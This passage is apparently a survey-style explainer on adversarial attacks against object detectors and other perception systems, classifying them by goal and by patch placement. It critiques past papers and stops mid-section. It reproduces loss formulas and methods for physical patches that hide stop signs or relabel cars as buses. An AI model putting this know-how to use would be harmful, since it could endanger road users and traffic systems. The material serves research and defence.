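# Adversarial attacks on perception systems, classified by goal and by placement of the perturbation

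## What does a perception system report, and in what ways can it be made wrong?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns readings from a camera, a laser scanner or a radar into a description of what is nearby, such as a car ahead, a pedestrian on the left or a stop sign at the corner. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and some traffic lights act on these descriptions. Neural networks now produce most of these descriptions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which engineers fit to labelled examples.

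An adversarial attack on a perception system is a deliberate change to the scene, the sensor or the signal that makes the system's description wrong. Researchers call the change a perturbation, and call it an adversarial patch when it covers one bounded region, usually as a printed pattern. The first attacks on deep networks, around 2014, altered the pixels of stored images, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. An attacker on a street has no access to the pixels and must change something the sensor will pick up. Attacks differ in the error they are meant to cause and in where the perturbation is placed, and the possible errors depend on what the system reports.

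### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier takes a picture and returns either one label for the whole picture or a probability for each possible label. It is designed for pictures that show one main thing. An object detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of objects, which may be empty. Each entry has a box around part of the image, a class label and a confidence score. A classifier always gives some answer, so its only possible error is a wrong label. A detector can also miss an object or list one that does not exist.

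Detectors produce this list by proposing many boxes and discarding most of them. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family of detectors, which appears throughout the literature on attacks. The original network divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and proposed two boxes per cell, giving 98 candidate boxes for every image, whatever the scene contained. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacked YOLO v2, which has a 19 by 19 grid with five boxes per cell, or 1,805 candidates.

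Most candidate boxes cover only road, sky or wall. To separate these from the rest, the network gives each box two kinds of score. The objectness score is its confidence that the box contains an object. For each class, a class score gives its confidence that the object, if there is one, belongs to that class. The detector multiplies the two and drops every box whose product falls below a fixed confidence threshold.

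Several boxes around the same object usually remain after this cut. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score and deleting others that overlap it too much. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which two boxes count as duplicates only if they also have the same class label, so a "car" box and a "bus" box around one vehicle can both end up in the list.

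Current detectors differ from this scheme in two ways. Recent YOLO versions no longer compute an objectness score, as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes, so whether a box is kept depends on the class score alone. And YOLO26, presented in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), can do without non-maximum suppression. By default it outputs at most 300 detections and is trained to give each object one box. An optional second output produces 8,400 candidates per image and still needs the suppression step, as do most detectors built on convolutional networks, the older and still common design. How an attack works is still easiest to see in the two-score scheme, which most published attacks targeted.

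### Two errors, and four cases in numbers

A false negative is a real object that the detector fails to report, and a false positive is a reported object that is not there. Strictly speaking, a wrong label is both, because the detector has missed a stop sign, for example, and reported a speed-limit sign that does not exist. But researchers treat it as a separate outcome because the detector still reports an object at the roadside, which it would not do if it had missed the sign entirely.

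A small example shows how each error comes about. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, the default for YOLO v2.

| Case | Objectness | Highest class score | Product | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.9 | 0.9, stop sign | 0.81 | Stop sign |
| Stop sign, objectness lowered | 0.25 | 0.9, stop sign | 0.225 | Nothing |
| Stop sign, rival class raised | 0.9 | 0.8, speed limit | 0.72 | Speed-limit sign |
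| Blank wall, both scores raised | 0.6 | 0.7, stop sign | 0.42 | Stop sign |

The second row shows a hiding attack. The class score for "stop sign" is unchanged, but the score for whether the box contains an object has dropped, so their product falls below the threshold. The third row shows a misclassification attack. In YOLO v2 the class scores of a box add up to one, so if a rival class scores 0.8, the true class scores at most 0.2. Multiplying that by the object score of 0.9 gives at most 0.18, which is below the threshold. Many later detectors score each class separately, so the attacker may have to lower the true class's score as well as raise the rival's. The last row shows a phantom-object attack.

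An attack's success rate is always measured at a particular detection threshold. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 at 0.1 instead of 0.25, which puts the sign in the second row back in the list. They also used an implementation of another detector, Faster R-CNN, with a default threshold of 0.8. Scores from different models are not on the same scale, but applying 0.8 to the table would remove both the phantom and the speed-limit sign, turning the misclassification into a hiding. The detector's operator chooses the threshold as a compromise between the two errors, because lowering it recovers missed objects but also lets in more false ones.

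To hide a sign, an attacker has to push every candidate box that might report it below the threshold, because any box left above it puts the sign in the list, whereas a phantom needs only one box above the threshold. This doesn't necessarily make phantoms easier to create in practice, because the attacker has to raise a score where nothing in the scene supports it.

A LiDAR unit sends out short laser pulses and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Many thousands of echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. A neural network looks for groups of points shaped like cars or people and, as with camera images, returns boxes with labels and scores. A radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance from the delay of the returning wave and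 the object's speed from the shift in frequency. Its software keeps the returns that stand out from the noise. Both sensors can miss an object if too little energy comes back or the points form no familiar shape. Both can also report an object that is not there, because a signal alone does not show whether it was reflected by a surface or sent by someone else's transmitter.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

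Attackers compute these patterns by gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train networks, rather than designing them by eye. In training, engineers define a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. They compute how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient), move all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, adjusts the pixels of the pattern instead, and uses a loss that is large when the detector is right.

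For a patch, the general form in *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending detectors in vehicles, is

X′ = M · A(P) + (1 − M) · X

Here X is the original image and P is the patch. The transformation A scales, rotates and warps the patch to look as it would in the scene, and M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. X′ is the original image with the patch pasted in. The attacker feeds X′ to the detector, then computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels of P.

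The choice of loss determines the kind of error. To hide a stop sign, Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any cell. The maximum is a natural choice because a single surviving box defeats the attack. Lowering the highest objectness score has since become the usual approach, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). If a model has no objectness score, the attacker lowers the class scores instead. A misclassification attack needs a loss that rewards the rival class, and a phantom-object attack needs one that rewards objectness and class score where there is no object. The loss often includes further terms that penalise colours a printer cannot reproduce.

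A pattern that works on one photograph tends to fail on the next. Lu, Sibai and colleagues measured this in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017). They computed perturbations for individual photographs of stop signs, printed the results on office paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, the YOLO detector found 65 percent of the unaltered prints and 29 percent of those altered by the most effective of three methods. At a metre and a half, it found 28 percent of the unaltered prints and 27 percent of the altered ones. The second comparison is only weak evidence that the attack fails at a distance, because the detector missed most of the unaltered prints too. But the team's explanation, that the fine detail in the pattern blurs with distance, is plausible. They also drove a car towards printed signs, somewhat smaller than real ones, attached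 to an actual stop sign. In one case the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others.

The remedy is to build the variation into the search. Instead of lowering the loss for one image, the attacker lowers its average over many viewing conditions t:

choose P to minimise the average over t of L( f( X′(P, t) ) )

where f is the detector and L the loss. The conditions include distance, angle, lighting, position in the frame and small errors of colour. Some attackers photograph the object under real conditions, others simulate the changes at random in every round of the search, and many do both. A pattern that survives the averaging cannot depend on detail that only one view preserves. This has a price. The pattern usually has to be larger or more conspicuous than one that needs to work only once.

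In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters, and can either send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs, or build the perturbation against another model and hope that it also works on the target. A perturbation that works on both models is said to transfer. This happens because networks trained on similar data for the same task come to rely on similar features, though the extent of transfer varies considerably.

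*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports tests of camouflage-like clothing patterns that were optimised against one model, YOLOv10b, and then tried on models from YOLO generations 9 to 12. The tests measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reported boxes match the real people in the images. Compared with random patterns in the same colours, the optimised ones lowered average precision by about 0.37 on average, with drops ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least. This was a fairly easy test of whether the patterns transfer to other models, because the people were computer-rendered, no cloth was printed, and all the models belong to one family.

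### The dispute of 2017

In 2017 it was unclear whether adversarial attacks could fool a detector in the physical world. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had shown that a road-sign classifier misread stop signs with posters and stickers on them from a range of distances and angles. That October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors on the published pictures and videos of those signs. They used YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions to examine and then labels each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. The team ran no significance tests because they thought the effect was too strong to need any.

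Their explanation concerns who draws the box around the sign. In the classifier experiment, the experimenters cropped each image to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before classification. The sign therefore always filled the picture, at the same size and in the same position, and much of the apparent robustness to distance and angle may have come from the cropping. A detector has to find its own box, and does so imprecisely. The usual scoring rule accepts a box whose intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5, which permits a large error. The pattern therefore reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled by different amounts from frame to frame, and has to work under all of them.

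Lu and colleagues gave two further reasons. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so the attacker has more undisturbed evidence to overcome than in a 32-pixel crop. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box to decide what is inside it, and a tight crop discards that context.

The argument explains well why those particular signs failed, but it is a much weaker reason to expect all such signs to fail. A shifting box is one more source of variation, and an attacker can average over it just as they can over distance or light. The team claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector, and that there were good reasons to doubt one existed.

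In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed approaches to real stop signs, took frames from twelve of the videos, and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across all of them. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single digital image, but a pattern that worked across views had to be obvious to anyone, and printed signs needed even larger changes. They tested three printed designs, and Faster R-CNN still detected the two milder ones in most close views. The most extreme design fooled it more often, but the result depended on the background. In front of trees, the detector found the brighter print of this design in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. In front of open sky, it found the same print in 22 of 24 close frames. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign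 succeeded only occasionally. Lu and colleagues took these results to suggest that the box-prediction step acts as a kind of natural defence by increasing the size of the perturbation an attacker needs.

More reliable physical attacks followed in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used posters and stickers to hide a real stop sign from YOLO v2. In preliminary tests, they also made it report nonexistent stop signs on a wall and a cupboard. Their first perturbations failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random in every round of the search.

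## What is the classification by goal and placement, and where did it come from?

The early attacks on road signs differed in the error they caused and in where the pattern was placed. In 2022 Shapira and colleagues recorded both differences in a table comparing their attack with nine earlier ones. One column gives the goal, which is to misclassify an object, hide it, or add a phantom object. Another gives the placement of the patch, which can be anywhere in the frame, on the target object, on the sensor, or on a new object created to fool the model, making twelve combinations of goal and placement.

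The team had designed a patch for a car's bonnet that makes a detector report the car as a bus, and they made the classification only to show that nobody had done this before. Its two columns can still be used to sort attacks on any detector.

### The ten entries

Three of the ten attacks targeted image classifiers. *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown and colleagues (2017), presented a sticker that made several classifiers classify images as "toaster" whenever it was in view. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues altered physical stop signs, which set off the dispute of 2017. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and blank signs so that a classifier identified them as traffic signs.

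The other seven entries are attacks on detectors. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) pasted a small square into a stored image, usually in the corner. *Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) used several small patches per image. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) printed whole stop signs with a distorted red background. Zolfi and colleagues put a translucent patch on the camera lens. Thys and colleagues (2019) hid people from a detector with a printed patch, and Xu and colleagues (2020) did so with a pattern on a T-shirt. The tenth entry is Shapira and colleagues' own label-switch patch.

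| Placement | Misclassification | Hiding | Phantom object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the frame | DPatch; Adversarial Patch (classifier) | DPatch; Object Hider | DPatch |
| On the target | Physical-world attacks (classifier); label-switch patch | Thys and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Empty |
| On the sensor | Empty | Translucent patch | Empty |
| On a new object | Rogue Signs (classifier); ShapeShifter | Empty | Empty |

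Seven of the twelve cells have at least one entry. The three classifier attacks could only go in the misclassification column. Without them, the team's own attack is the only entry for misclassification on the target, which is the point the team wanted to make.

The empty cells are weak evidence that an attack is impossible, or even that nobody had tried it, because nine earlier attacks are a small sample. For example, the table omits a 2018 phantom-object attack in which Eykholt and colleagues used stickers, which count as a new object, to make YOLO v2 report nonexistent stop signs. *bAdvertisement* (February 2022) belongs in the same cell. It describes a lottery advertisement with a speed-limit sign worked into one of the winning numbers, aimed at the camera of a commercial driver-assistance system, the Mobileye 630 PRO.

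### Where the goals came from

The distinction between missed objects and phantoms is older than attacks on detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson, Sears and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Typical targets then were spam filters and programs that watch a network for intruders. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system as a false negative, as when a filter lets spam through. An availability attack makes the system useless, usually through false positives, as when a filter discards so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off. In *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter.

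Hiding a stop sign resembles an integrity attack, and flooding a car with phantom signs resembles an availability attack. Eykholt and colleagues drew the second comparison, suggesting that attackers could use their stickers for denial-of-service attacks on road-sign detectors. The match is imperfect, because a single phantom that makes one car brake at the wrong moment does harm without making the system useless. The older pair also has no category for a wrong label, because a spam filter has only two possible outputs.

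The names for attacks on detectors date from 2018 onwards. Eykholt and colleagues called their two attacks disappearance and creation. They distinguished creation from earlier work because it produces a detection where there was none, rather than turning one object into another. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) wrote of hiding and appearing attacks, which they described as existing types. Their appearing attack makes the detector mistake the printed pattern for an object the attacker has chosen.

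Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, added the wrong label as a third goal and gave all three a common derivation. A detector learns by comparing its output with a correct list of objects, and its training loss has one part for whether a box contains an object, one for the box's position and one for its class. Chow and colleagues kept this loss and replaced the correct list with a false one:

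- For vanishing, the list is empty, and the attacker changes the image to lower the loss.
- For fabrication, the list is what the detector normally reports. The attacker raises the loss, which drives the output away from that list and fills the image with false boxes.
- For mislabelling, the list has the usual boxes with wrong labels, and the attacker lowers the loss. The wrong label can be the class the detector thought least likely or its second choice.

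*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), a later paper by the same group, links each goal more closely to a single score. In that paper, vanishing and fabrication attacks both use the objectness part of the loss, and mislabelling attacks use the class part.

Their results also show why a study has to report more than a single overall score. On one version of YOLOv3, tested on a standard set of photographs, mean average precision (average precision averaged over all classes) was 83 percent without an attack. It fell to 0.3 percent under vanishing, 1.4 under fabrication, and 1.7 or 4.6 under mislabelling, depending on the choice of wrong label. A reader can't tell from these scores which error occurred. To separate vanishing from fabrication, Chow and colleagues used recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports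 that are correct. Vanishing lowers recall, and fabrication lowers precision.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most recent of these vocabularies for patches, which distinguishes hiding, creating and altering. The table matches up the names, including those in *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge".

| Source | Misclassification attack | Hiding attack | Phantom-object attack |
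|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | No name | Disappearance | Creation |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | No name | Hiding | Appearing |
| Chow and colleagues, 2020 | Mislabelling | Vanishing | Fabrication |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | Altering | Hiding | Creating |
| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | Target or non-target attack | Hiding | Appearance or creating |

These terms are nearly equivalent. Fabrication in *TOG* means many false boxes with no particular label, whereas creation and appearing usually mean one chosen object. Zhu and colleagues define altering only for image classifiers, so their term does not cover attacks that change a detected object's label but leave its box in place.

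Classification by placement is more recent than classification by goal. Chow and colleagues did not need it, because they spread a faint change over every pixel of a stored image. Placement matters once the attacker has to choose where to put the perturbation. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) observed that nearly all earlier physical attacks on detectors had used something that overlapped the object of interest, and they studied patches that do not. Zolfi and colleagues then added the sensor as a third placement by putting a patch on the lens.

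### How well the codes fit the papers

Shapira and colleagues claimed that no earlier attack had made a detector misclassify an object with a patch on that object. Whether this is right depends largely on how one classifies ShapeShifter. In that attack, Chen and colleagues altered only the red part of a stop sign image, so that people could still read the white letters, and printed the result as a complete sign. Shapira and colleagues coded it as a new object carrying a perturbation. One could just as well call it a stop sign with a perturbation on its surface, and the danger Chen and colleagues had in mind was a car missing a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues described the ShapeShifter posters as replacing the road sign. Moreover, Shapira and colleagues coded the physical-world attacks on classifiers as on the target, even though those attacks used posters as well as stickers.

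Their choice has some merit, because the two attacks need different kinds of access. Someone who prints a sign needs a place to put it up, while someone with a patch can stick it to an object that is already there. But if ShapeShifter counts as an attack on the target, the cell was not empty in 2022. The label-switch patch was then new in a narrower sense, because it covers only part of the object and a single pattern works on many different cars.

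ShapeShifter's goal code is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues optimised one sign to look like a person to the detector, one to look like a sports ball, and one to look like anything but a stop sign. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions. The detector reported the "person" sign as a person in 13 photographs, which is a clear misclassification. It reported the "sports ball" sign as a sports ball in six and as a cake in eight. The results looked quite different when they drove towards the signs with a camera running.

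| Sign optimised as | Frames | Intended label | Other wrong label only | Stop sign | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 1 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 0 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | None set | 6 | 0 | 361 |

Across the three videos, the detector found no object at the printed sign in 859 of 1,217 frames (71 percent). It recognised an ordinary stop sign beside it in every frame, so poor visibility doesn't explain the misses. These outdoor results make ShapeShifter more of a hiding attack than a misclassification attack.

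The threshold explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues counted every detection with a score of at least 0.3, although their software's default was 0.5. In four of the 13 indoor photographs where the detector reported a person, the highest score was below 0.5. At the default setting, the detector would have reported nothing in those four, and the same sign would have counted as hidden.

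DPatch has all three goal codes and the placement "anywhere in the frame". Liu and colleagues made an untargeted patch, which pushes the detector's boxes and labels away from the true ones, and a targeted patch, which they trained as though it were the only object in the picture, with a class such as "tv". With the targeted patch in the corner, Faster R-CNN detected a television there with a probability of 0.997 or more and detected nothing else. This hides the other objects from elsewhere in the frame. The phantom television is in the same place as the patch, so for that goal the patch counts as a purpose-made object.

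The evidence that DPatch also causes misclassification is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' example of the untargeted patch, YOLO outputs the labels "sofa" and "person" for a scene with a bicycle, but they note that the predicted box has shrunk to a dot. Since the box no longer covers the bicycle, it is more accurate to say that the detector missed the bicycle and reported something else that was not there than to say that it relabelled the bicycle.

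Object Hider has the same placement code as DPatch, but the two attacks treat position in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues compared a DPatch fixed in the corner with one at random positions and found mean average precision of about 25 percent in both cases. Zhao, Yan and Wei found position crucial for Object Hider. They searched each image for the regions to which the detectors were most sensitive and put their patches there. For detectors such as Faster R-CNN, they also gave boxes detected in the clean image nine times the weight of other boxes, to concentrate the perturbation on the main objects. They do not count how many patches ended up on an object, but many probably did. Object Hider's goal code, hiding, is right, but its placement code means only that the patch could go anywhere, not that it stayed off the target.

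The code for Rogue Signs is based on the model that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked, a classifier. But the classifier was the second stage of a traffic-sign detection system. The first stage finds circular shapes in the video frame and passes them to the classifier, and the system discards any shape that the classifier labels with low confidence. In their example, the classifier labelled an ordinary logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, so the system rejected it. It labelled the altered logo "stop" with a confidence of 1.0, so the system accepted it. This is a phantom-object attack because the alteration made the system report a sign where it had reported none.

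These corrections change the bottom row of the grid most. Both entries in the misclassification cell move out of it, and the phantom cell, which was empty in 2022, now contains Rogue Signs and the television example from DPatch.

### Rules for the boundaries

Most of these disagreements disappear if one codes each affected object separately and compares the system's output with what it would have been without the attacker. Each remaining boundary between categories needs its own test.

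Whether an attack counts as misclassification or hiding depends on which boxes in the detector's final list, at the threshold its operator uses, overlap the real object by at least the usual 0.5. If those boxes all have the wrong label, the attack is a misclassification. If there are no such boxes, it is a hiding. If the detector lists one car as both a car and a bus, the attacker has added a false report without removing the true one. For video, it is best to classify the goal by the loss the attacker used and to report the share of frames with each outcome separately, as Chen and colleagues did.

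A wrong report is a misclassification if there is a real object at that spot of a kind the system is supposed to report, and a phantom if there isn't. For example, a stop sign reported as a speed-limit sign is a misclassification, because there is a traffic sign at that spot. A logo or a lottery number reported as a traffic sign is a phantom.

A perturbation is *on the target* if the perception system should report the object carrying it for what it is, and *on a purpose-made object* if not. ShapeShifter's printed stop sign is one that drivers are meant to obey, so the system should report it, and the perturbation is on the target no matter who made the sign. An altered logo should not be reported, so it is a purpose-made object. A drawback of this rule is that an obstacle an attacker builds and leaves on the road so that cars fail to detect it also counts as a target, although the attacker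 never had to touch anyone else's property. Shapira and colleagues' category of new objects would preserve that difference, but it would also put a poster glued over a stop sign in one class and the same poster on its own post in another.

This rule also makes goal and placement partly dependent on each other. A purpose-made object can only produce a phantom, because an object that the system should report but doesn't is classed as a target. Two of the cells that were empty in 2022, hiding with a new object and phantoms on a target, therefore stay empty by definition.

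A perturbation is *on the target* if it lies on the surface of the object whose detection changes, and *elsewhere in the frame* otherwise. For example, a patch in the corner of the picture is elsewhere in the frame if it makes the detector miss a bicycle in the middle. Some methods, like Object Hider, can use either place, so each image has to be classified separately.

With light, it can be hard to tell whether a perturbation is in the scene or on the sensor, because an attacker can shine it at a road sign or straight into a camera. A workable test is to imagine a second camera of the same model next to the first. If it would record the same disturbance, the perturbation is in the scene. Light projected onto a real stop sign and a picture of a stop sign projected onto a wall are both in the scene. The first is classified as on the target and the second as a purpose-made object. A beam aimed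 into one lens, or a film stuck to it, affects only that camera, so it is on the sensor.

Researchers have not settled on a common way to classify attacks that use light. Khan and colleagues group studies by Man and colleagues and by Sato and colleagues under one method, projecting a false image or signal onto traffic signs. Their text lists both as physical-world attacks, but their main table classifies the study by Man and colleagues as an attack on the sensor. Some attacks need to alter the scene and interfere with a sensor at the same time. The roadside patch of Zhu and colleagues works only while sound disturbs the motion sensors that steady the camera.

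### Other ways to sort attacks

The review by Khan and colleagues covers 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars published from 2019 to 2025, so it leaves out ShapeShifter, DPatch and the other work from 2018. It sorts the studies along seven dimensions, including sensor type, the processing stage at which the attacker interferes, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the attack surface. This reveals patterns that sorting by goal and placement alone would not show. For example, in 41 of the 48 studies, the attacker manipulates the input to the sensors rather than a later stage of processing.

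Its treatment of goals is less consistent. The main table has one column for misclassification and one for "misdetection and tracking". The second covers both objects that the system misses and phantoms that it reports, so readers cannot tell which studies produced phantoms. Another table separates hiding from appearance attacks and includes a goal that Shapira and colleagues' scheme lacks, moving an object's box away from its true position. For placement, Khan and colleagues distinguish only the physical world from the sensor, which puts patches on the target, patches elsewhere in the frame and purpose-made objects in a single class. They also warn that a gap in their taxonomy does not necessarily mean that an attack is impossible, and the same is true of the empty cells of 2022.

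Surveys of patch and physical attacks often sort them by the attack's form or the model's task. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists ShapeShifter under "image-based attacks" and gives its aim as causing misclassifications or false detections, without separating the two. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) has a section for each task, and its section on detection puts DPatch next to the disappearance and creation attacks of 2018. This arrangement helps readers find the techniques that exist for a given kind of model, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether an attack will make a car fail to stop or stop for no reason.

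The broadest scheme is the 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also covers language models and attacks on training data. For models that make predictions, it sorts the attacker's objectives into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. NIST treats evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer, as integrity violations. Hiding a pedestrian, mislabelling a sign and creating a phantom car therefore all fall into the same class. The term "integrity" was narrower in 2006, when Barreno and colleagues used it for attacks that work through false negatives.

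## How does a pattern on an object change its label or hide it?

A pattern stuck to a stop sign can make a detector report a speed-limit sign or report nothing. Both attacks can use the same material in the same position on the sign. They differ in the objective, the quantity the attacker minimizes when computing the pattern.

### The two objectives

Take all the candidate boxes that overlap the object enough to count as reports of it. For each box b, write o(b) for its objectness score and c(b, k) for its score for class k, and let τ be the detector's threshold. The attacker has hidden the object if

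o(b) · c(b, k) < τ for every such box b and every class k.

To relabel the object as a target class t, the attacker needs

o(b) · c(b, t) ≥ τ for at least one box b,

and t must also have the highest class score in every box that stays above the threshold.

An attack can hide an object by lowering either objectness or the class scores. Lowering objectness alone is enough, because it multiplies every class score in the box. A relabelling attack has to change the class scores while keeping objectness high. Suppose a pattern meant to relabel a stop sign raises its "speed limit" score to 0.8 but also lowers objectness from 0.9 to 0.3. The product is 0.24, just under a threshold of 0.25, so the detector reports nothing and the attack unintentionally hides the sign.

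*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) defines each goal as a margin that the attacker tries to push below zero. Here f(i) is the model's probability for class i, and s is the true class.

| Goal | Margin to push below zero |
|---|---|
| Hide the object | highest f(i) over all classes, minus τ |
| Relabel it as t | highest f(i) among classes other than t, minus f(t) |
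| Give it any wrong label | f(s), minus highest f(i) among classes other than s |

To hide an object, the attacker only has to push its highest score below a fixed threshold. To relabel it as t, the attacker has to raise the score for t above that of the highest-scoring other class, which can change during the search. For example, if the target is "speed limit", a pattern that lowers the score for "stop" may raise the score for "yield" first.

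The scores to attack also depend on how the detector represents regions with no object. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) gives the losses for five detectors. YOLOv3 has separate objectness and class losses, so Li and Shafto used the objectness loss to hide an object and the class loss to relabel it. SSD and RetinaNet, which also find and label objects in a single pass, treat "background" as one more class. Hiding an object from them amounts to relabelling it as background, so Li and Shafto used the class loss for both goals. Faster R-CNN has an objectness score in the stage that proposes regions and a background class in the stage that labels them. Li and Shafto attacked both the objectness and class losses to hide an object, but only the class loss to relabel it.

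### Early relabelling attacks on signs

The stop-sign stickers of Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, which set off the dispute of 2017, targeted a classifier. In the notation of Eykholt and colleagues, who later adapted the method to detectors, the attacker chose the perturbation δ to minimise

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + N(M · δ) + average over photographs i of J( f( x_i + T_i(M · δ) ), t )

The mask M confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, so it can look like graffiti. The first term keeps the change small, and N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The photographs x_i show the sign from different distances and angles, and T_i warps the pattern to match each one. J is small when the classifier's output is close to the target class t. The formula has no term to keep the sign "present", because a classifier always returns a label.

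A pattern meant to change the label a detector gives an object can hide the object instead. Chen and colleagues' ShapeShifter, also from 2018, was meant to make Faster R-CNN give stop signs a different label, but in the road tests described earlier the detector usually reported nothing at the sign. Eykholt and colleagues, working at the same time, hid signs and left changing the label while keeping the bounding box for future work.

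### The label-switch patch

In 2022, Shapira and colleagues used a patch to change the label a detector gives to cars. Some traffic lights use a roadside camera to give buses priority, and they wanted such a camera's detector to report a private car as a bus. They computed one universal pattern to work on the bonnet of any car.

In each round of the search, Shapira and colleagues pasted the patch onto the bonnets of the cars in a frame of surveillance video, ran the detector, computed the loss and adjusted the patch. A bonnet's position within the car's bounding box changes with the car's position in the frame, so they wrote a projection function to follow it. Thys and colleagues' earlier method pasted the pattern in the middle of the box, which on a car is roughly the windscreen. When Shapira and colleagues trained a patch that way and tested it on toy cars, it succeeded in 63 to 70 percent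 of frames, compared with 95.9 percent for the patch trained with their projection function.

The label-switching part of the loss has two terms:

L = λ · (average of −log(1 − c(b, car)) over boxes currently labelled "car") + (1 − λ) · (average of −log c(b, bus) over all boxes on the car)

The first term falls as the "car" score approaches 0, and the second falls as the "bus" score approaches 1. Another term smooths the colours so that the pattern survives printing. Shapira and colleagues gave the "bus" term more weight because otherwise the "car" score could fall before the "bus" score had risen. The boxes' scores would then drop below the threshold, and the detector would discard the boxes before they could be labelled "bus".

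The "bus" term covers all boxes on the car, whatever their current label, so the attacker needs a way to find them. Partway through the search, the patch may have turned some "car" boxes into "truck" boxes. An attack that selected only boxes labelled "car" would stop pushing these towards "bus". Shapira and colleagues therefore located each car in the unaltered frame and kept every candidate box in the altered frame that overlapped it enough.

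Shapira and colleagues did this matching before non-maximum suppression, which merges overlapping boxes only if they have the same label. If the patch changes only some of a car's boxes from "car" to "bus", the detector reports both a car and a bus, which they called a double detection. To measure how much the matching helped, they trained another patch without it, using only the boxes that the detector labelled "car" in the altered frame. The success rate was 94.6 percent with matching and 55.3 percent without it, and the double detection rates were 12.2 and 42.6 percent.

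The better result comes from a digital test on YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5. The team pasted the patch onto 1,084 cars in frames held back from training. A patch of random colours switched the labels of 4.2 percent of these cars. On clips other than the training clip, the optimised patches switched the labels of 88 to 93.5 percent of cars, so they did not depend on one scene. A patch optimised for "truck" instead of "bus" switched 88.9 percent.

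For the physical test, the team put the printed patch on two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed them driving towards the camera. The detector reported a bus in 95.9 percent of frames, compared with 3.7 percent for a printed random patch. Each video lasted only three or four seconds, and toy cars cannot reproduce the glare, dirt and distance of a real junction. The placement and shape of the patch also mattered. The patch worked in 83 percent of frames on the boot, and a narrowed version worked in 72.6 percent on the bonnet. It worked in 94.2 percent on the door, but double detections rose to 33.3 percent.

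Double detections also affect the headline figure. In the digital test, 94.6 percent of cars counted as switched and 12.2 percent received both labels. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some cars count in both, and the share reported only as a bus is therefore between 82.4 and 87.8 percent. For the toy cars, the same calculation gives 88.4 to 92.5 percent of frames. A double detection does not count as a misclassification under the rules given earlier, but it would still trigger a traffic light that gives priority to any reported bus.

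The patch transferred poorly to other models. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of cars switched to "bus" and the second is the percentage of double detections.

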